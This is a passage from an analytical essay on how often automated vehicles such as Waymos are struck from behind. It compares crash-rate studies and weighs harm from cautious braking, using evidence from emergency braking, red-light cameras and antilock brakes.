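Goodall reviewed 256 crash reports that companies testing automated vehicles in California had filed between October 2014 and March 2020. For human drivers, he used a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. The equipment recorded minor bumps, so the study's definition of a crash was similar to that of the California reports. Young and old drivers were over-represented among the volunteers, so he weighted the results to match the ages of American drivers.

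| Vehicles | Struck-from-behind crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All automated vehicles | 17.2 | 14.2 to 20.7 |
| Cruise | 43.6 | 33.5 to 56.0 |
| Waymo | 10.4 | 7.5 to 14.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0 to 16.0 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1 to 9.4 |

Other drivers hit the automated vehicles from behind nearly five times as often as they hit the volunteers' cars. Much of that gap came from where the companies tested. Most of Cruise's crashes were in downtown San Francisco, and most of Waymo's were along commercial roads in and around suburban Mountain View. Waymo's rate was about 1.4 times the human rate for business areas. Goodall considered that difference statistically insignificant, but a rough calculation from his intervals puts the ratio between 0.95 and 2, so the excess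 may well have been real.

Cruise's rate is harder to explain away, because the lower bound of its interval is twice the upper bound of the human interval for urban areas. However, the human urban rate is based on only about five crashes, and few American downtowns are as dense as San Francisco's, so Goodall couldn't rule out the environment as the explanation.

Goodall also compared crashes in which the struck vehicle was stopped with those in which it was moving. Automated vehicles were struck 8.9 times per million miles while stopped and 8.4 times while moving. The volunteers were struck 0.6 times while stopped and 3.0 times while moving, so the gap was much wider for stopped vehicles. For moving vehicles, most of the gap disappeared when Goodall used human drivers in business areas, whose rate was 6.5. He concluded that if the automated vehicles' behaviour mattered, the cause was probably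 when and where they stopped, not how hard they braked.

This weakens the sudden-braking explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a vehicle that brakes hard may already have stopped when the driver behind hits it. In the earlier two-car example, the front car had almost stopped when it was hit, and a report could easily have described it as stopped.

The combined figures also hide a large difference between the two companies. Waymo's vehicles were stationary in 79% of the crashes in which they were struck from behind, compared with 30% for Cruise's. Applying those shares to each company's overall rate gives roughly 31 crashes per million miles for moving Cruise vehicles, more than four times the urban rate for human drivers. For moving Waymo vehicles it gives about 2, well below the rate for human drivers in business areas. Waymo's excess was all in crashes where its vehicles were stopped,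 as Goodall's conclusion would suggest. Cruise's was mostly in crashes where its vehicles were moving, which fits the braking problem that later led to its recall.

The volunteers' low rate of being struck while stopped is a little suspicious. Only about 18% of their crashes from behind happened while they were stationary, whereas 65% of human-driven vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary in the national sample of police-reported crashes that Jang used. The volunteers' crashes included many minor bumps, so the 18% and 65% figures could both be right. But Jang's figure for driverless vehicles was 52%, so on that data automated vehicles are not unusually likely to be stationary when struck from behind.

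### Fifty million driverless miles

In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads, or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the vehicle had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They kept 159 crashes, including doubtful cases, and 64 of the 159 involved driverless Waymos.

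Those Waymos had driven about 50 million miles. The researchers compared their crashes with police-reported crashes from about 222 billion miles that people had driven in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. They had already dropped the Waymo crashes that people probably wouldn't have reported, so they didn't need to estimate how many crashes people fail to report.

The next table shows how many two-vehicle rear-end crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage.

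| Role in the crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 22 | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 22 | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

The two human figures are equal because every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle in each role. Waymo was the vehicle in front in 13 of its 15 crashes, or 87%, compared with 50% for human drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes of both kinds than human drivers, but its vehicles so rarely ran into others that hits from behind made up most of its crashes. The higher share therefore doesn't show that Waymos attract crashes from behind. If they had never run into another vehicle, the share would have been 100%, even though the people behind them would have been in no more danger.

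Jang's study measures the mix of crashes (shares) rather than how often they happen (rates), so it can include every company that reports crashes, even those that don't publish mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the study found about 12 in which the driverless vehicle struck another for every 100 in which it was struck, with an interval of 5 to 23. Excluding the dominant company raised the figure to 14 and widened the interval to 0 to 45.

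Jang's method, known as quasi-induced exposure, uses the number of times a vehicle is hit as a stand-in for how far it has driven, so it is a poor guide to harm behind the vehicle. Teoh and colleagues' counts of 2 and 13 give a ratio of 0.15. If sudden braking had doubled the number of times the vehicles were hit from 13 to 26, the ratio would have fallen to 0.08, and the fleet would have looked better at avoiding collisions. Jang acknowledges this problem but sees no sign of it in his data, because driverless vehicles weren't stationary unusually often in rear-end crashes. That is a weak test for the same reason as in Goodall's study.

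The interval around 0.60 matters because it is based on only 13 crashes. When the human data are this plentiful, the interval for a rate ratio R based on n crashes runs approximately from

R ÷ e^(1.96/√n) to R × e^(1.96/√n).

With 13 crashes, the factor is 1.72, which gives an interval of 0.35 to 1.03. The study is therefore compatible with a reduction of nearly two-thirds and with no reduction, but a reduction is much more likely than an increase. The fact that the interval crosses 1 has no special significance. If the same rate had continued for another eight million miles, adding two crashes, the upper end would have fallen just below 1. The result for running into the vehicle ahead is far more secure, even though it is based on only two crashes, because human drivers would have had 22.

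The interval accounts for chance, but not for the researchers' judgments in classifying crashes. Classifying one crash differently would move the ratio by about 0.05. The researchers also compared Waymo with human drivers across whole urban areas, and San Francisco's includes Oakland. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so the two groups were probably driving on rather different streets.

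The rear-end figures also leave out some of the people most at risk. Teoh and colleagues put any crash involving a motorcyclist or cyclist in a separate category, whatever its direction. A motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo would therefore not be among the 13. All four collisions in NHTSA's Zoox case involved motorcyclists or cyclists, so a rate calculated this way could have missed Zoox's problem entirely.

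### Rear-end crashes in Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have used more miles and a different definition of a crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) divided crashes into 11 types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The researchers also found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes involving cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, among others, but not in rear-end crashes. No type showed a significant increase.

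Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The numbers below are for crashes in which anyone was reported injured, whether or not they were in the Waymo.

| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
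| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes have fallen by less than any other type in the table. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but would make up about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes.

This rear-end category includes both crashes in which the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead and crashes in which it was hit from behind. The 169 crashes expected of human drivers would divide about evenly, with about 85 of each kind. If Waymos still hit the vehicle ahead about 9% as often as human drivers do, as Teoh and colleagues found, they would have done so about 8 times. The other 80 crashes would be hits from behind, giving a rough rate ratio of 0.95.

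The result is similar for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Waymo had 34 such rear-end crashes, compared with 57 expected for human drivers. By the same calculation, Waymo's vehicles were struck from behind in about 31 of them, compared with 28 or 29 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

On this estimate, other drivers run into Waymos about as often as they run into human-driven cars, at least in crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Almost all of the 48% improvement would then come from Waymos not running into others. The estimate is less favourable than the 40% reduction in Teoh and colleagues' study, although a ratio of 0.95 still falls within that study's interval.

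The definitions of injury may explain much of the difference. Teoh and colleagues generally dropped crashes in which someone complained of pain but left the scene, while Waymo counts any alleged injury. Sore necks are common after rear-end crashes, so the definition probably matters more for these crashes than for most other types. Waymo also corrects every type of injury crash for the same 32% under-reporting. If people are less likely to report a sore neck than a broken leg, that correction is too small for rear-end crashes, and the human rate should be higher. The airbag figures are not corrected for under-reporting.

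Empty vehicles bias the injury figures in the opposite direction, because nobody inside can be hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 81% of the crashes involving empty Waymos damaged only property, compared with 55% of those with someone aboard. Counting injuries therefore understates how often people hit a fleet that drives empty much of the time. Waymo notes that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, so the airbag count avoids this bias.

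Waymo publishes the identifying number of every crash in its figures, so someone could greatly improve on this estimate by reading the 88 reports and separating the two roles properly. If the rate ratio under Teoh and colleagues' definition were 0.60, its interval at Waymo's present mileage would be about 0.47 to 0.76, which is narrow enough to settle whether the reduction is real.

### Why the recent results look better

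Goodall found that automated vehicles were struck nearly five times as often as human-driven ones, and Teoh and colleagues found a rate 40% lower. Better software may not explain the whole change, because the studies also differ in other ways.

The two studies counted different crashes. Goodall included every bump, while Teoh and colleagues dropped 209 of the 262 rear-end crashes in their sample as too minor for a police report. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Both studies could be right about the same fleet if it has more light bumps than human drivers do but fewer serious hits.

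The studies also covered different companies. Cruise accounted for more than half of the crashes from behind in Goodall's records, although Waymo had driven most of the miles. Cruise ended its driverless operations in October 2023, and Teoh and colleagues calculated rates only for Waymo. A better comparison for their 0.60 is the 1.4 that Goodall's figures give for Waymo in business areas. The improvement is then still clear, but much smaller.

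The earlier vehicles usually had a safety driver, who could prevent a crash, or cause one by taking over abruptly. In 18 of the crashes that Goodall counted, a person had taken control just beforehand. Excluding those crashes lowers the overall rate from 17.2 to 14.5. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates of all types in San Francisco and found that automated vehicles with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Among vehicles without a safety driver, Cruise's crashed more often than Waymo's. This suggests that crash rates depend on the company as well as on whether a safety driver is present, though Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there and Cruise about three-quarters of a million.

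Software has very probably improved as well, but nobody has isolated its effect. Goodall saw no clear trend from year to year. Waymo's earlier figures, through December 2025, show 44% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected, and its later figures, through June 2026, show 48% fewer. Subtracting the earlier figures from the later ones gives 31 crashes in six months against about 67 expected, a reduction of 54%. The difference could be due to chance, and only the later figures include Atlanta. Waymo pools all its software releases in these figures because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare.

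Other drivers may also have learned to expect Waymo's stops, which could lower the rate even if the vehicles stop the same way as before.

### What would show an externality

A developer has much more influence over whether its vehicles run into others than over whether a distracted driver runs into one of them at a red light. Even a perfect vehicle would sometimes be hit from behind, so one would expect rear-end crashes to fall least. Their smaller improvement is therefore not by itself evidence that Waymo's caution harms the people behind.

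A low rate doesn't rule out an externality either. Suppose human drivers would be struck from behind 20 times over some distance, always at stops they had to make. Over the same distance, an automated fleet makes those stops more smoothly and is struck nine times at them, but it is also struck three times while stopping for hazards that don't exist. Its rate ratio is 12/20, or 0.6, even though its needless stops caused three crashes. The rate ratio can't measure this externality because it compares the fleet with human drivers rather than with the same fleet driving differently.

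It would help to break the rate down by reason for stopping. Let s be the number of stops per mile for a given reason, such as a red light, a pedestrian or a false detection, and let h be the chance that someone hits the vehicle during such a stop. The rate of struck-from-behind crashes is then the sum of

s × h

over all the reasons, counting any hard braking as a stop. A fleet that works mainly in dense cities will have a high s at red lights, which says nothing about its software. A high s for false detections, or a higher h than human drivers have when stopping for the same reason at the same kind of place, would be much more telling.

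A developer could get even better evidence by changing the braking software in half of its vehicles, chosen at random, and sending both halves to the same streets at the same times. If the vehicles with the old software were hit from behind more often, the difference would be due to how it brakes. Such crashes are rare, though. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, 0.26 per million miles, each half would have to drive about 100 million miles to be hit 26 times, so the developer would probably have to count near misses too. It would also have to count any extra crashes in which its vehicles hit something ahead.

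No company has published such a comparison. Without one, the rates put some limit on how large the problem could be for Waymo, but they can't show how many of the crashes in which its vehicles were struck from behind were avoidable.

### What the data leave out

Some of Waymo's most impressive safety figures come from insurance claims, but these figures are the least informative about following drivers. Waymo cites research led by the insurer Swiss Re, whose later study covered 25 million driverless miles. Property damage claims were 88% below the human level, and bodily injury claims were 92% below it. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

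These are liability claims, which people file when they think the other side should pay. A driver who runs into the back of a Waymo usually has a poor case against the company, so most struck-from-behind crashes never lead to a successful claim against Waymo. The studies are good evidence that Waymo causes less of the harm it would have to pay for. But a vehicle that braked at random and was often hit from behind could also have a fairly good claims record, as long as the drivers behind were always blamed.

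Companies file crash reports regardless of who was to blame, but they also write the descriptions in them. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. He thinks the model was reflecting how the companies described events. Teoh and colleagues also worked from these descriptions, though people may read them more sceptically than the model did.

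Reporting is least reliable when nothing touched the automated vehicle, because the company has to learn of the crash before it can report it. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone further down the road, the robotaxi may have left before anyone connects it to the crash.

Most companies report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues judged that 50 Cruise crashes, 10 Zoox crashes and 10 from other companies would have merited a police report, but could not calculate a rate for any of these groups. Goodall could calculate one for Cruise only because California required companies to report their test miles. The company whose braking record looks best also publishes the most data, while outsiders cannot tell whether Zoox, which recalled its software over braking, had a high or low rate of crashes from behind. Teoh and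 colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised operation.

The June 2025 change to the Standing General Order has since removed many minor crashes from the federal data. Teoh and colleagues welcome the new damage threshold because it is closer to the one for police reports and because reading every crash description by hand is becoming impossible as fleets grow. The change removes little that studies of serious crashes need.

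Losing reports of minor crashes is a greater loss for anyone looking for an externality. About 80% of the rear-end crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample were below their police-report standard, and many crashes like them are now exempt from reporting. A simple count of struck-from-behind crashes will therefore drop after June 2025 even if nothing has changed on the road. Minor bumps are also the most plentiful evidence that a vehicle stops in ways people don't expect. A new company with a million miles might have ten of them before its first injury, and under the current rule NHTSA might not receive a report of any of them.

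## Adding up the harm to everyone involved

Braking that causes a crash behind a vehicle may prevent a worse one ahead, so even a complete count of the crashes behind a fleet's vehicles wouldn't settle whether they should brake less. Anyone judging that has to measure the harm from both kinds of crash on the same scale.

The calculation starts with an alternative, a definite way in which the system or someone else could have behaved instead. For each group of people and each severity of injury, take the number of injuries expected under the actual behaviour and subtract the number expected under the alternative. Then weight each difference by severity and add them all up. Net harm is

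Σ w(X − Y)

where X is the expected number of injuries of one severity in one group under the behaviour, Y is the number under the alternative, and w is the weight for that severity. The Σ means adding over every group and severity. A negative result means that the behaviour reduces harm overall. The groups should include people in the automated vehicle, pedestrians and cyclists ahead of it, drivers and riders behind it, their passengers, and anyone hurt in a crash that never touches it, like the people in the pickup on US 101.

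### An invented example

Suppose a developer is considering making its vehicles brake earlier, when a collision with a pedestrian is still fairly unlikely. All the numbers in this example are invented. Over 10 million miles, the change would cut the number of pedestrians hit from 3 to 2, but raise the number of struck-from-behind crashes from 3 to 8, or perhaps to 17 if drivers react badly to the extra stops. A pedestrian hit causes 0.2 serious injuries on average, and a crash from behind causes 0.02.

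| Per 10 million miles | Old trigger | Early trigger, 8 crashes behind | Early trigger, 17 crashes behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians hit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Struck-from-behind crashes | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Serious injuries to pedestrians | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Serious injuries from crashes behind | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| All serious injuries | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The early trigger prevents a net 0.1 serious injuries if it adds 8 rear-end crashes, but causes a net 0.08 if it adds 17. The two effects cancel out at ten added rear-end crashes for each pedestrian hit avoided, because hitting a pedestrian is ten times as likely to injure someone seriously as a rear-end crash.

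The early trigger looks like an improvement in both cases under a fault-only score, which includes harm to pedestrians but not the rear-end crashes. It looks worse in both cases under a plain count of crashes, which rises from 6 to 10 in one case and 19 in the other. Only a sum that includes everyone involved and accounts for severity distinguishes the two cases.

The developer should report the harm to each group as well as the total. In the better case, serious injuries fall by about 15% overall, but injuries from crashes behind the vehicle more than double. The caution that protects pedestrians puts the people behind at greater risk, and a developer that published only the total would conceal this.

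The result also depends on who is following. If crashes from behind averaged 0.04 serious injuries each, perhaps because many of the followers rode motorcycles, the break-even point would fall to five and the better case would have no net benefit. Small groups can account for much of the worst harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that the vehicle struck was a motorcycle or a medium or heavy truck in over 40% of fatal rear-end crashes, but in only a small share of nonfatal ones.

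### Compared with what

Whether the cautious system appears to increase or reduce harm can depend on what it is compared with. In the worse case, there are 0.74 serious injuries. If human drivers covering the same miles would hit 5 pedestrians and be struck from behind 10 times, there would be 1.2 serious injuries at the same severities.

| Alternative | Serious injuries under the alternative | Net harm of the early trigger |
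|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.20 | −0.46 |
| Same system, old trigger | 0.66 | +0.08 |
| No trip | 0 | +0.74 |

All three comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to admit a fleet would compare it with human drivers, or with whatever its passengers would otherwise have used, such as a bus. An engineer choosing between two versions of the software should compare them with each other. The comparison with no trip suits a robotaxi circling while it waits for its next customer, since it could have parked.

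A company can therefore choose the more harmful of two versions of its driving system and still truthfully say that its vehicles are safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. This is strong evidence for letting the fleet operate, but it doesn't show whether the vehicles would do less harm if they braked differently.

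### Automatic emergency braking

Carmakers faced this trade-off before there were robotaxis. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't responded. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police-reported crashes in 22 US states to compare cars that had these systems with similar cars that didn't. Unusually, it counted how often other drivers ran into the equipped cars as well as how often the equipped cars ran into others.

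| System | Running into the vehicle ahead | Being struck from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning only | −27% | −13% |
| Automatic braking up to 19 mph, no warning | −43% | −12% |
| Collision warning and automatic braking at higher speeds | −50% | +20% |

The low-speed result comes from Volvos that had the system as standard, so Cicchino had to compare them with other makes. For the other two systems, she compared cars of the same model with and without the option.

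An average car runs into the car ahead as often as it is struck from behind. If the most effective system cut the first kind of crash from 100 to 50 but raised the second from 100 to 120, the total would fall from 200 to 170. This 15% reduction is less than a third of the 50% reduction in the first kind alone.

Total harm falls as more cars have the system. If every car had it and the two effects multiplied, rear-end crashes would fall to 60% of their former number (0.5 × 1.2). Even the last driver without it would probably benefit. That driver would run into others 20% more often, because every car ahead brakes automatically, but would be struck half as often, because every car behind does too. These calculations assume that the system caused the whole difference in crash rates. But it was optional, and Cicchino (2018), in *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and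 Front Automatic Braking*, cautions that people who buy such systems may differ from those who don't.

Later evidence on the benefit to people ahead of the braking vehicle is similar. Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* reports on a study that linked data on 98 million vehicles to police records and found that automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49%. Braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9%.

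Researchers don't always look for harm to people in the vehicle behind. In her General Motors study, Cicchino found 68% fewer rear-end crashes that injured people in other vehicles, but she counted only crashes in which the equipped car ran into someone. That figure would not include a driver hurt by running into the equipped car.

*Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023) studies pickup trucks. One of its analyses compares how often the trucks struck other vehicles with how often they were struck. Like Jang's comparison, this makes a system look better if it causes the trucks to be struck from behind more often. The study also calculates striking crashes per registered vehicle, which avoids this distortion but still leaves out harm to the people behind the trucks.

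### Red-light cameras

A red-light camera affects human drivers much as a fault-only score affects software, because it penalises one kind of mistake but not the crashes people have while avoiding it. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) describes the choice facing a driver as the light turns yellow. Continuing saves time but risks a fine and a collision with crossing traffic, while stopping risks a collision from behind. A camera makes the fine almost certain for anyone who runs the light, so some drivers will now stop even where stopping is more dangerous, as long as the expected fine outweighs the added danger to them. They may do this even if they judge the risks correctly.

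The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) covered 132 junctions in seven US cities and counties. Authorities tend to put cameras where there have been many crashes, and after an unusually bad year crashes would probably fall anyway. To allow for this, the researchers estimated how many crashes each junction would have had without a camera, using its own crash history and that of similar junctions.

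| | Right-angle crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without cameras | 1,542 | 2,521 |
| Observed with cameras | 1,163 | 2,896 |
| Change | −379 | +375 |
| Change in crashes with a definite injury | −55 | +32 |
| Change in total cost | −$18.5 million | +$5.9 million |

Red-light cameras prevented 379 right-angle crashes but added 375 rear-end crashes. They still had a net benefit of about $39,000 a year per junction, in 2001 dollars, because right-angle crashes tend to be more severe.

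How much worse a right-angle crash is than a rear-end one depends on how severity is measured. Of the crashes expected without cameras, about 23% of the right-angle ones and 5% of the rear-end ones involved a definite injury, which makes a right-angle crash at least four times as bad. But dividing the expected costs by the expected crashes gives about $43,000 for a right-angle crash and $28,000 for a rear-end one, so by cost it is only 1.6 times as bad. The researchers noticed that injuries the police had recorded as merely possible were surprisingly expensive in rear-end crashes, very likely because many turned out to be whiplash. Counting only definite injuries therefore understates the harm from hard braking.

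Later reviews found that red-light cameras reduce right-angle crashes and increase rear-end ones, but their estimates of the net effect differ. *Red light for red-light cameras?* (Erke, 2009) found that the studies with the best controls gave the least favourable results. In those studies, rear-end crashes rose by about 40%, right-angle crashes fell by about 10% and crashes overall rose by about 15%, although none of these effects was statistically significant. *Still red light for red light cameras?* (Høye, 2013) added newer studies and found similar figures for the two crash types. Among crashes with injuries, however, right-angle crashes fell by 33% and rear-end crashes rose by 19%.

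Cohn, Kakar and colleagues combined 38 studies in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (2020), the most favourable of these reviews and one of the most recent. They found 24% fewer right-angle crashes, 19% more rear-end crashes and 20% fewer injury crashes, with no clear effect on the total number of crashes. They considered most of the studies methodologically weak.

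Gallagher and Fisher avoided the problem of how authorities choose junctions by studying Houston, where a public vote ended the use of cameras. The city had cameras at 66 junctions until November 2010, when residents narrowly voted to ban them and it switched them all off at once. They compared crashes there before and after the switch-off with crashes at similar junctions that had never had a camera. Right-angle crashes rose by 26% once the cameras were off, and all other crashes fell by 18%. Right-angle crashes are only about a third of the total at a typical junction, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. The total fell by a statistically insignificant 3%, and injury crashes did not rise.

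The researchers concluded that Houston's red-light cameras had probably made people worse off on balance. Morel (2020) reports in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, a summary of the published version, that the cameras made no difference to public safety even after allowing for severity. The researchers found a loss once they also counted things like the extra time people spent waiting at lights.

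Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein's *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras* had found something very different in the same city, with almost 30% fewer collisions at junctions with one camera. Gallagher and Fisher's criticism of earlier work may explain part of the gap. If cameras are installed at junctions that have recently had unusually many collisions, a study of the installation can credit them with a fall that would have happened anyway. A study of the removal is less prone to this error, because the voters removed every camera at once, whatever each junction's recent record.

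Researchers agree more about where cameras are worth having. The Federal Highway Administration's researchers found the largest benefits at junctions with a high ratio of right-angle to rear-end crashes, and Gallagher told Morel that cameras could work at junctions where right-angle crashes are common year after year. Setting a vehicle to brake early might likewise reduce harm on streets full of pedestrians and increase it on a fast road with few of them. A single total for a whole city would then hide both effects.

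### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They also shorten stops on wet roads, by a median of 14% in US government track tests. That helps a driver avoid the car ahead but leaves the car behind less room to stop.

In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans looked for both effects. He worked at General Motors, which made antilock brakes standard on seven 1992 models after not offering them on the 1991 versions. Using crash records from five states, he compared how often cars from each model year ran into other vehicles with how often other vehicles ran into them. He used other cars to correct for ordinary differences between model years. On wet roads, the ratio of striking another vehicle to being struck was 48% lower for the cars with antilock brakes.

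A lower ratio could mean that the cars hit others less, or that others hit them more. To separate the two effects, Evans assumed that antilock brakes don't affect how often a car is hit in the side, and used side impacts to estimate how much each group was driven. By this measure, the brakes reduced the risk of running into the car ahead by 32% and raised the risk of being struck from behind by 30%. The second figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the real increase could be very small or nearly 60%. On dry roads, Evans found no clear change in either risk.

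Evans also describes an experiment in Munich that randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes. The two groups crashed equally often but in different ways, and the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they seemed to prevent. The researchers concluded that the brakes had reduced harm, which a count of crashes alone would not have shown. Drivers can also offset some of the benefit. A study of 213 taxis in Norway found that drivers with antilock brakes followed other vehicles more closely.

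Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, re-examined the question for NHTSA with data from 1995 to 2007. They found that antilock brakes reduced cars' overall involvement in crashes by 6% but hardly changed their involvement in fatal ones. The brakes therefore look worthwhile only if injuries and damage are counted as well as deaths.

The small change in fatal crashes combined larger changes in opposite directions. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell by 13%, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. The brakes appear to have moved some of the risk from people outside the car to people inside it, which is the opposite of an interaction externality. Kahane and Dang could not explain the increase in run-off-road crashes.

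Their method for fatal crashes could not detect an increase in cars being struck from behind. They needed a control group of crashes that antilock brakes were unlikely to affect, and included cars struck in the rear, reasoning that most of these drivers "did nothing to precipitate a collision". If the brakes did make such crashes more common, as Evans found on wet roads, the control group would grow and the brakes would look better than they were. For collisions with other vehicles, they reported the effect on what they called culpable involvements, so they had sorted crashes by blame before anyone weighed the harm.

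### Whether a careless driver's injuries should count for less

So far, a broken leg has counted the same whoever suffers it. Some people would give less weight to the following driver's injuries, because that driver could have kept further back. The law already presumes that this driver was negligent, and it may seem unfair to expose a pedestrian to more danger to protect a tailgater.

Economists who study accidents usually start from the fact that both sides can take care. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the sum of what accidents cost and what it costs to avoid them. If the system spends x on care and the follower spends y, the aim is to make

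x + y + P(x, y)L

as small as possible, where P is the chance of a crash and L is the harm it does to everyone. Each side should take more care as long as an extra dollar of it saves more than a dollar of expected harm.

Calabresi's work also led to the idea of the cheapest avoider, the party who could prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Making that party pay for accidents gives it a reason to prevent them. When a vehicle is struck from behind, the cheapest avoider often seems to be the driver behind, who only has to drop back a little.

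But the system may still need to take care if the follower is unlikely to. Suppose a certain kind of stop causes $5 of expected harm when someone is close behind. The follower could remove the risk by keeping back, at a cost of $1 in lost time, and the robotaxi could remove it by braking more gently, at a cost of $2. The follower can prevent the harm more cheaply. But if only half of all followers keep back and the robotaxi can't tell which ones do, braking gently prevents $2.50 of harm on average, which is more than its $2 cost. It is no longer worthwhile if more than 60% of followers keep back.

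Preventing the crash may also take less effort on the robotaxi's side. Its software has data on when and why it is about to brake, and one update can change how the whole fleet stops, whereas thousands of drivers would each have to change a habit. Evans and his colleague P. H. Gerrish made a similar point about human drivers in 1996. In a passage that appears in Landin Chiropractic Care's *Antilock Brakes and Rear End Collisions*, they wrote that the lead driver "has many techniques available" to reduce the risk from behind.

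In this model, L includes the careless driver's injuries in full, because fault helps decide who should pay for injuries but doesn't change how severe they are. The economics therefore supports giving everyone's injuries equal weight when choosing how a system should behave, and a court can still make the tailgater pay.

If robotaxis always braked gently for people close behind, more people might well follow closely. A defender of the discount could therefore object that protecting tailgaters encourages them. But any extra crashes belong in the forecast of how many there will be, and discounting the injuries as well would count the same effect twice.

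The argument from fairness is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on incentives. Someone who creates a danger arguably has a weaker claim to protection from it than someone just crossing the road. In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planning algorithm for automated vehicles that included responsibility among its principles for distributing risk, alongside reducing total risk and protecting the worst-off.

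In the invented example, discounting injuries to people behind changes the conclusion only in the worse case. In that case, the early trigger adds 0.28 serious injuries behind and prevents 0.2 ahead, so it becomes an improvement if injuries behind count less than 71% as much as injuries to pedestrians. In the better case, it adds 0.1 and prevents 0.2, so it is already an improvement, and a discount strengthens the case for it.

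The discount is most plausible for a tailgater who sits half a second behind a robotaxi to make it hurry, but few followers do that. Ordinary highway headways are less than half of what RSS required in Hasuo's example, which assumed a human reaction time. A rule that discounted injuries to everyone in breach would therefore apply to most drivers and would hardly single out the reckless.

A motorcyclist is a harder case. The rider in Las Vegas was probably at fault, but the mistake was understandable. A small misjudgment that would dent a car driver's bumper can kill a rider, so discounting harm to people at fault would give the least protection to those whose injuries are most out of proportion to their mistakes. Software also can't reliably tell who is at fault. A rider may be following closely because a car has just forced them over, or because the robotaxi has just changed lanes in front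 of them.

A passenger in the following car had no control over the gap, so even people who would discount the driver's injuries should count the passenger's in full. The robotaxi's braking affects both of them. Suppose each crash from behind in the worse case causes 0.01 serious injuries to the driver and 0.01 to a passenger. If the driver's injuries count for half, the 14 added crashes do harm equivalent to 0.21 serious injuries, still slightly more than the 0.2 that the early trigger prevents.

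Another proposal gives extra weight to harm to people who never agreed to the risk. A robotaxi's passengers chose to ride in it, and its owner profits from the trip, but the people around it didn't agree to the risk. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a related position in 2017, saying that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who aren't involved.

Giving double weight to people who did not agree to the risk makes no difference to the choice of braking trigger, because neither the pedestrian nor the people behind agreed to it, so the harm to both is doubled. It matters when the trade-off is between the robotaxi's own passengers and people outside. If a way of braking prevented 0.1 serious injuries to passengers and added 0.06 to people behind, it would reduce total harm under equal weights. With double weight for people outside, the added harm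 would count as 0.12 and outweigh the benefit.

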